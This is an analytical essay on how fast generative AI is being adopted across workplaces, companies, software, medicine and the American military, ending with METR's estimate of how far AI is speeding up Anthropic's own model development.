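The share of people aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI has since risen to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Their series starts at 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024. That starting figure is higher than the one they first published, so using the original would overstate the rise.

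The share of working hours in which people use AI has also grown, but from a much lower base than the share of workers who use it. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the same survey, American workers used AI in 4.1% of their working hours in 2024 and 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. The share of hours workers said it saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. Over the same period, the share of employed adults who used it for work in a given week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%.

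Dividing these figures by one another shows that the average weekly user had AI's help for 5.8 hours of a 40-hour week in 2024 and 6.4 hours in 2026, if users work about as long as everyone else. The time saved per user stayed at about two and a quarter hours, even though models improved greatly. New users may be lighter users who pull the average down, but most of the overall growth still came from more people using AI a little.

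In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers said in March that they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. About 30% of those users hadn't used it in the past week, so about 38% of all workers had, close to the 39% in the other survey. Among those who had used it that week, 15% said AI had saved them more than four hours, while 13% said it had saved them no time or made their work take longer.

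AI use varies widely by industry. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16% of American employees used AI daily in August 2026. The share was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% everywhere else. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. The share of workers using AI reaches a fifth in more than 80% of occupations, but it reaches half in only 40% of occupations and less than 3% of job tasks.

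### What firms report

Firms report less AI use than their staff do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The gap is partly due to most businesses being tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. Some staff probably also use AI without the knowledge of the person who answers the survey for their firm.

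Older figures from the same business survey aren't comparable with newer ones. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart that joined the two series would show a false jump in adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption under the old wording grew by 68% in the year to September 2025.

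Firms' plans point to steady growth. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve found adoption in line with that by the end of June. In the newer survey, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. Executives expected little change over a longer period. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that when executives in seven countries were surveyed in mid-2026, only 4% of firms, on balance, expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. If they are right, most of the growth will have to come from heavier use in firms that already have AI. But a three-year forecast is much less reliable than a six-month one, because executives can't plan around products that don't exist yet.

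### What customers pay

Spending has grown far faster than the number of users. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late August. That revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

Annualised revenue, or "run rate", extrapolates recent sales to a full year, so it exceeds what a fast-growing company has actually received. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) takes the $81 billion figure from the company's filing with the American securities regulator. Anthropic's revenue over the first nine months of the year was about $33 billion, combining $16.3 billion for the first half (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026) and $17 billion for the third quarter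 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). Even so, third-quarter revenue was 12 times as large as in the same quarter a year earlier.

In the spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year after overtaking OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's pace of three- to fourfold. Anthropic has since slowed to about 2.4-fold a year, based on a rise in its revenue run rate from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion three months later. OpenAI's growth sped up over roughly the same months, with its run rate rising from just over $40 billion to the roughly $70 billion that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives for November. If these numbers are comparable, the two companies' combined run rate has grown about fourfold a year since August, much as it did in 2025.

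One explanation You and Bye consider for the surge earlier in the year is that coding agents became good enough for serious work around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5, in late 2025. ChatGPT had a similar effect on OpenAI, whose revenue rose more than tenfold in 2023 and then only threefold in 2024. On this account, the models improved steadily until a product passed a threshold and use jumped, as in the clerical job with 100 steps. Growth would then slow until AI crossed another threshold, perhaps by managing large projects or doing other kinds of office work.

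Spending on AI can grow faster than hours of AI-assisted work because those hours measure people's time, not computing power. A programmer who spends an hour asking a chatbot questions and one who spends it directing ten agents both report one assisted hour, but the second may use a hundred times as much computing power. The second kind of use is growing. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding work was moving from conversations with its Claude models to automated workflows, in which software calls the model directly. The surveys of hours therefore probably understate how much work people hand over to AI. The revenue figures also cover the whole world, while the surveys cover only the United States.

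Todd calls revenue the hardest measure of AI to game, because customers have to spend money. But revenue reflects what customers expect to gain, and some are paying for experiments they will abandon. Nolan reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so its sales don't show that AI earns more than it costs to supply.

### Why output per hour has hardly moved

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The table lists it with the other measures.

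| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 44.6% (third quarter of 2024) | 61.8% (second quarter of 2026) | About 20% a year |
| American working hours with AI assistance | 4.1% (2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) | About 28% a year |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $30 billion (start of 2026) | About $150 billion (autumn of 2026) | About fivefold in under a year |
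| American output per hour | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% in a year |

AI revenue can grow quickly while productivity barely changes, because AI is still a small part of the economy. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, which they put at around a thousandth of the world economy. If customers got five dollars' worth of extra output for every dollar they spent, world output would be 0.5% higher, which is hard to detect among everything else that affects it. If spending then tripled every year and the return stayed the same, the gain would be 1.5% after one year, 4.5% after two and 13.5% after three. Economists could go from arguing about whether AI had any effect to seeing an extraordinary boom within about two years, even though spending grew at a constant rate.

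You and Bye calculate that tripling every year would make the industry as large as today's world economy in about six years. They use this calculation to show that either the growth slows soon or AI reshapes the economy, and they don't regard it as a reasonable forecast.

Saved hours also raise productivity growth only while the savings keep increasing. An office that saves 2% of its time this year and the same 2% next year becomes more productive only in the first year. The rise in time saved from 1.6% to 2.2% of working hours took about seven quarters. If workers had turned all the saved time into more output, that rise would have added roughly 0.35 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, but some presumably went home earlier or did the same work more carefully.

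A useful technology can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the J-curve. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* cites MIT research that found such a dip when manufacturers adopted AI.

The dip follows from the way statisticians calculate productivity:

output per hour = goods and services produced / all hours worked

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. In the first year, ten of them stop their usual work to clean up data, write new procedures and train the others. The remaining 90 produce 90 units, but the firm still employs 100 people, so output per worker falls by 10%. In the second year, five people are still working on the change and the other 95 are 10% more productive than at the start, so the firm produces 104.5 units. In the third year, everyone is back at their usual work and 25% more productive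 than at the start, so the firm produces 125 units. The new procedures were a valuable investment from the beginning, but statisticians generally don't count them as output in the way they count a new machine as output of the firm that built it.

Many firms appear to be near the start of reorganising their work around AI, like the factory owners who had bought electric motors but not yet moved their machines. In a Gallup poll in May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations with AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked.

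The J-curve is a weak argument for expecting a boom, however, because a technology that never justifies the effort of adopting it would produce the same dip. American productivity also hasn't dipped. It is growing at an ordinary rate, which is consistent with a small gain from AI, a larger gain that reorganisation is cancelling out, or no effect.

### Developers who were slower with AI

Programming should be among the first places where AI saves time, because computers can check much of the work and programmers can undo a mistake before any customer sees it. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they already knew, and could use AI on about half. According to Fortune, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it and still believed afterwards that it had helped them.

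The trial was small, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower, and the models used, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now far out of date. Developers who know a project thoroughly also have less to gain from an assistant without that knowledge. The result is most useful as a warning about self-reported time savings, including those in the surveys of working hours.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included no effect, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new developers.

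METR considers even these figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks, nine of which take two hours each with or without AI. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI, so AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the measured saving is zero. Because withholding tasks can hide savings in this way, METR thinks that its estimate is probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but it can't tell by how much.

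Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making a polished interactive chart for a minor result. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The true effect on an experienced programmer in 2026 is probably well above zero but well below threefold.

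### From more code to more software

Programmers can write code faster without customers getting more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, comparing those who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%.

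Most of that gain did not reach customers. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% increase in coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use.

The economists estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means with great difficulty. A standard formula for two inputs with that elasticity, which start out equally important, is:

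output = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is AI effort and H is human effort, each measured against its starting level of 1. If H stays at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises output by 26%, and even unlimited AI effort would add almost nothing more. Output is soon limited by the work people still have to do, which is deciding what to build, checking it and releasing it. The estimate describes the tools and companies of a particular period. An agent that could also check and release software would change the elasticity, which measures how easily AI effort can replace human effort.

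*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined changes that five coding agents proposed to popular projects and concluded that the supply of human reviewers is becoming the bottleneck. The agents' proposals contained security warning signs no more often than people's did, so code quality was less of a problem than many maintainers had feared. But proposals from Anthropic's Claude Code were about eight times the typical size of the others and waited longer for a first review.

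Even so, AI is spreading quickly in code that other software depends on. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, searched 5,682 widely used open-source projects for changes that programmers had declared as involving AI. The share of changes with such a declaration rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Many programmers don't declare AI's involvement, so the true share is higher, and some of the elevenfold growth may come from increased disclosure. No survey of ordinary office work has recorded growth nearly that fast.

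### Fixing flaws and testing drugs

In software security, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, a November 2026 article in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had been fixed.

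An AI system can search for software flaws day and night. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to confirm each report, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and publish a new version, which users still have to install. If AI finds 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers fix 100, the backlog grows by 900 a month, and a better model makes it grow faster. Maintainers may not have had time to deal with some of the newer reports in the ledger, so the 4% will probably rise.

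Drug development is even slower because its later steps are tests in patients. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug it found with AI to treat lung scarring. Phase 3 is the large trial that normally comes before approval. The company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, describes the trial as the first of its kind for a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, so doctors might be able to prescribe the drug in 2029 or 2030.

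Better models can do little to shorten drug trials. Doctors have to observe whether the drug slows the disease, and the disease progresses at the same rate however the drug was designed. If a drug took four years to find and eight to test, making the search ten times as fast would shorten the whole process from 12 years to 8.4. A further tenfold improvement would save only about four more months.

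Of these delays, code review seems the easiest for AI to shorten. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that automated reviews already outnumber human ones for some agents. A company that trusts its tests can let an agent release small changes to the company's own software. Maintainers could also use AI to write and check fixes, though someone must still be responsible for the result. Programming could therefore change faster than companies can easily adapt, while medicine still has years to prepare for drugs that AI has already found.

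## How fast AI spreads through armed forces

Armed forces have strong reasons both to adopt AI quickly and to wait. A rival may adopt it first, and a general can order staff to use a new tool, whereas a software company can't order its customers to. But mistakes kill people, and an army can't fully test its methods until it fights. It might add AI to one task after another for decades and still fight much as before, or it might change its whole way of fighting within a few years.

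Analysts call the second outcome a revolution in military affairs. *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”* (Daniels, 2022) divides such a revolution into four parts: new technology, military systems that use it, new ways of operating, and a new organisation to carry them out. In the Second World War, the German army and its opponents all had tanks, but the German army also separated its tank units from soldiers on foot so that the tanks could move at their own speed. In 2022 Daniels found rapid progress in AI technology, some progress in military systems, and almost none in operations or organisation. The technology and the systems have since advanced a great deal, so the dispute is now mostly about whether armed forces are changing how they operate and organise.

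### Money and organisational change

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the pace of military change with his adoption-capacity theory. The theory holds that an innovation spreads quickly if it requires little money and little organisational change. The financial cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether civilian customers also want the technology. Railways spread across Europe because merchants needed to ship goods, and armies then used them to move troops. Stealth technology has no civilian market, and few countries can copy it.

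Armed forces struggle to reorganise around an innovation that threatens what they regard as their main task or the standing of the officers who lead them. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at using battleships, so it treated the carrier mainly as a base for aircraft that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship. They used carriers as floating airfields that could attack on their own, and Britain lost its lead in carriers.

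Horowitz applied the theory to Project Maven, then a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video automatically. He thought the military would adopt it fairly easily, because software that sorts footage doesn't threaten any high-status job. By contrast, the American military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The theory implies that the same military can adopt AI quickly where it speeds up an existing job, but slowly and reluctantly where it would replace pilots or shrink their units.

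Maven's later growth fits that prediction, but such explanations are easier to apply afterwards than beforehand. Horowitz concedes that it can be hard to measure an organisation's ability to adopt a technology until it has tried.

### What armies did with electricity

In *Engines of power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023) expect AI to change armed forces profoundly but late. They compare AI with electricity, another general-purpose technology, meaning one that most sectors use and whose benefits come from many later applications.

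Around 1890, writers on electrical warfare expected destructive rays and shells that delivered electric shocks. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of their guns. Electricity also helped them indirectly by letting factories mass-produce weapons. American industry built more than 250,000 planes during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

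These gains took decades. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Armed forces also struggled to hire people who understood the technology. Shortly before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while private employers paid people with similar skills about $100.

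Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. Russia, for example, had few electrical engineers and imported critical parts. When it fought Germany at Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from poorly protected messages and captured 100,000 men.

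To check whether Russia was simply worse at adopting anything new, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which spread through navies in the same period but had few other uses. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines. Its newest ones sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 there over the war. A country with weak industry could therefore master one narrow weapon even though it couldn't electrify a whole army.

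If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, counting from the neural network breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. This date is the weakest part of Ding and Dafoe's argument. They rely mainly on one historical case, and they acknowledge that AI, unlike electricity, can act autonomously. They also cite evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time to raise productivity. A navy can send AI software to computers it already owns, whereas electrification required installing dynamos and wiring in every ship. The Pentagon's recent choice of suppliers supports their point about civilian industry, which doesn't depend on the date.

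### Drones that still need pilots

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed American officials, people in the defence industry and people with experience of the front in Ukraine. He chose autonomous drones as his test case because they are among the hardest uses of AI, so his findings probably overstate the difficulty of adopting software alone.

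Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of drones and other unmanned vehicles a year. Most are small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and they are usually only as effective as the pilot. If jamming cuts the radio link, AI can keep a drone flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen. But many units use a fibre-optic cable between the drone and the pilot instead, which keeps a person in control throughout. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting.

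Weight is one obstacle to the spread of AI through armed forces. The best object-recognition models for small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions, and a small drone can't carry the batteries and chips to run much larger models. Models that reason about what they see decide too slowly for battle. Robot aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets have room for better computers, so Steckler thinks armed forces may end up with a few large autonomous aircraft and masses of cheap drones flown remotely by people.

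Even limited autonomy can make drones much more effective. A Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 each, and a report that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Suppose a $600 drone reaches its target 15% of the time without the module and 75% of the time with it. The module raises the price of each drone to $900 but lowers the average cost per arrival from $4,000 to $1,200. Each pilot also gets five times as many drones to their targets in the same number of flights. However, the strikes remained imprecise, so a drone that reached its target didn't necessarily hit it.

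### What a major war would change

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight types and considers what would happen to each in a total war with an equally powerful country, such as China.

| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry powerful computers | More money and talent, but the hardest problems could remain |
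| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing an ageing drone with helicopters until 2025, though some units left the drones at home | Resistance at first, then change |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Much faster decisions |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
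| Industrial challenges | American manufacturers need Chinese batteries and rare earth minerals | Higher output, but missing parts would take years |
| Testing and evaluation | A robot helicopter first flew in 2013 and got clearance for operations in 2019 | Faster tests, with some minimum of safety |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI update during fighting in 2024, unsure how it would work in combat | Still complex, however urgent the need |
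| Human oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq, and up to an hour in Afghanistan | Some faster approvals, but commanders would still decide |

War mostly shortens delays that come from decisions, such as whether to approve a new weapon. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and now takes as little as two weeks. It can accept the risk because the drones are cheap and soldiers stop using any that fail. Production and training are harder to speed up. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters. Although the aircraft was already proven, the first ones didn't arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to use them consistently.

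Suppose a new drone needs two years of contracting, one year of testing, and three years to build factories and train crews, one after another. If war cuts contracting and testing to a month each, the total falls from six years to a little over three, which may still be too slow to counter an enemy.

Armed forces can field some hardware faster than that. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that was used in combat less than a year later. The company had copied an Iranian design already in mass use, so this is better evidence of rapid production than of rapid invention.

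### Five thousand targets a day

Software has spread much faster than drones. The main example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. DefenseScoop (2026) describes it as a platform from the software company Palantir that combines data from many military systems and intelligence sources in one interface and speeds up finding and striking targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that all American combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, use it.

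An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, gave figures for the effect on targeting, which Steckler repeats. Staff once processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, raised the number to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of its war with Iran, the American military struck more than 13,000 targets:

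13,000 targets / 38 days ≈ 340 targets a day

At 5,000 a day, staff could have processed 190,000 targets in that time, so the military struck about 7% of the number Maven could in theory have handled. This comparison is rough, and Steckler doesn't make it. The 5,000 may be a peak rate, while the 340 is an average across busier and quieter days. Staff may also process targets they then reject, or process the same target again after a strike.

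The gap still suggests that something other than processing limited the campaign. In simplified form:

strikes per day = the lowest of targets processed, strikes approved and weapons delivered

Suppose an air force had enough aircraft and munitions for 340 strikes a day. If it processed only 100 targets a day, it could make only 100 strikes. Processing 1,000 targets would allow all 340 strikes, but processing 5,000 would add none. Claude could still have helped by giving commanders a better choice of targets or by freeing staff for other work, but a count of strikes would not show either benefit.

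Approval can also become a bottleneck. If each check took ten minutes, checking 5,000 targets a day would take 833 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. Commanders could add reviewers, shorten the checks or skip some. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), an official named Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". People would no longer write or send the reports, but commanders would still have to decide how far to trust them.

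Supplies also set a limit. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised Maven's part in the 13,000 strikes, then asked whether supply chains could support that pace for months or years. He said the Pentagon was good at tactical uses of AI, but not yet at connecting its logistics and procurement data.

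Steckler concludes that AI made the air campaign faster and larger but didn't bring strategic success or change how America fights. Strategic success is a demanding test for a targeting tool, because a war's outcome also depends on whether its aims were achievable. The finding about how America fights is more relevant, since a much faster version of a familiar air campaign isn't a revolution by Daniels's definition.

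### What user counts show

The Pentagon often cites the number of people who use its AI. Few companies have introduced a tool as quickly as it introduced GenAI.mil, a portal opened in December 2025 that gives staff commercial AI models for office work. The portal had more than a million users within about two months (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*). By late September 2026, it had more than two million in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

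However, the counts are hard to reconcile. That same week, another official said that 1.7 million people had ever used the portal, fewer than the weekly count. The official may have been using an old figure, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported almost the same total at the start of July. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described 1.5 million people as daily users. But in September the official put the number who used AI "pretty much every day" at about half a million (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

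The number of prompts is a better measure of how much work people hand over. The Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) said that more than 1.6 million people had entered "tens of millions of prompts" in the portal's first six months. Even 90 million prompts would be about 56 per person, or roughly two a week. People who joined late had less time to use the portal, and one prompt to an agent can start hours of work. Still, typical use was light, as it was in civilian offices. Fortune (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether the work is any good.

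Maven has fewer users, but they probably depend on it more. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper reports about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. The number therefore grew to about two and a half times its size in the eight months before January and doubled in the eight months after. A Pentagon official linked the latest growth to the war with Iran, but growth during the war was proportionally no faster than before it.

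Replacing old systems is stronger evidence of change than opening new accounts, because staff can't easily go back. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data analysis systems and is spreading into logistics and budgeting. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that NATO's version received full authorisation for exercises and missions in June. But sources told DefenseScoop (2026) in August that the Pentagon had disclosed very little evidence that Maven's use for command and control had moved beyond "fragmented deployments".

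### Whether to redesign the force early

In *The Case for Caution*, the former Pentagon official Morgan Plummer (2025) thinks the American military should not hurry to reorganise around AI. He recalls earlier redesigns that went wrong, including the US Army's in the 1950s. The Army expected small nuclear weapons to decide the next war, so it replaced its regiments with "Pentomic" divisions, each made up of five battle groups that could spread out to survive a nuclear attack. But the weapons proved politically unusable, and the battle groups were too small for long conventional fighting. The change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it actually had.

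In the early 2000s the Army tried again with Future Combat Systems, a plan for automated and unmanned formations. The technology didn't mature, and the failure cost tens of billions of dollars. Plummer fears a repeat, because AI can still fail in ways that matter in combat. In one test, marines got past an autonomous system's sensors by hiding in a cardboard box. Plummer would use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics and administration, but wait to restructure the force until soldiers trust the tools.

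Plummer's history is a list of disappointments, but the navies that reorganised around the carrier and the army that reorganised around the tank gained an enormous advantage over those that waited. The best argument for moving sooner is that reorganisation takes a long time. Steckler warns that once a major war begins, it may be too late to redesign training, supply and doctrine. Ukraine's leaders at first resisted small piloted drones as too crude, and Russia gained an early advantage. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces asked urgently for vehicles that could withstand mines, and hundreds of people died because of delays of several years.

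Suppose a redesign takes eight years and AI becomes decisive in three. An army that starts now is ready five years late, and one that waits until AI has proved decisive is ready eight years late. The early starter also risks building another Pentomic Army, because it has to guess what AI will be able to do. Either army would gain more from shortening the redesign than from changing when it starts.

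Small experiments can shorten the time AI takes to spread through armed forces. Plummer and Steckler both recommend them, though their emphasis differs, and Daniels notes that a force can experiment with new ways of operating before the technology is ready. In one American infantry division, a 13-person unit already builds and tests its own drones. But experiments help only if somebody reports the failures. In May 2025, according to Steckler, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly three quarters of the staff and 80% of the budget at its own testing office. An army that reorganises faster while testing less is more likely to repeat the mistakes Plummer lists.

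### Dependence on commercial models

The Pentagon no longer relies mainly on its own language models. At the conference Harper covered, a senior official said that staff were using "homebrew" models from military laboratories when the second Trump administration began. They now use Google's Gemini, and two more commercial products, Grok and ChatGPT, were added on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

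The armed forces can get commercial AI products months after the public. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February, but Pentagon staff could not use ChatGPT there until nearly seven months later. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes months of that time to security testing. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizons, the length of task the best models can finish could have doubled about twice during that wait.

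This dependence makes a secret military leap less likely. Governments could build the atomic bomb in secret partly because no company sold anything like it, but the best AI researchers and the largest stocks of chips are in commercial laboratories. Officials told Harper that a shortage of secure computing power was one of the Pentagon's biggest problems, because the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. It has asked Congress to fund data centres of its own, but Steckler notes that these take years to build.

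A government could still take control of a laboratory or get private access to an unreleased model. The leap would then be secret, though a company would have made it. Companies can also refuse to work with the military on some uses of AI. Google declined to renew its Maven contract in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has several suppliers and can often turn to another, so a refusal is more likely to delay it than to stop it.

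China may differ from the United States. Ding and Dafoe cite research that found weak links between China's armed forces and its civilian technology companies, while Steckler believes China has invested in the means of spreading technology that the United States lacks. These views don't necessarily conflict, because the research dates from 2013.

Rapid military adoption of a sudden commercial advance is much more plausible. Maven already has the users, data connections and classified networks, and the Pentagon plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks too. If a laboratory suddenly produced a far better model, officers could get it as an update to software they already use, once it had passed security tests and enough chips were available to run it. Planning and intelligence work might then change within months, even though the aircraft, stockpiles and chain of approval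 stayed the same.

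## Whether AI research can speed itself up inside the laboratories

Officers, doctors and office workers can't begin adopting a model until a laboratory releases it, but the laboratory's own researchers can use it to develop its successor as soon as it runs. If this makes their research much faster, the best models could become far more capable than anything in ordinary use.

Outsiders long had to judge whether AI was speeding up AI research from what the laboratories reported about themselves. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion for the models of the time but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

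### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then got a much closer look when its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They published their assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team worked from records and didn't try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

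Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade. METR called the estimate very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the earlier rate.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

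The true uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers only errors in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, a year would bring only about five extra weeks of progress.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. As with the step at Mythos, some of the acceleration may also be Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

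METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without the added help from AI, and that AI raises that rate by about 60%. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't the cause. It thinks other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much was due to AI.

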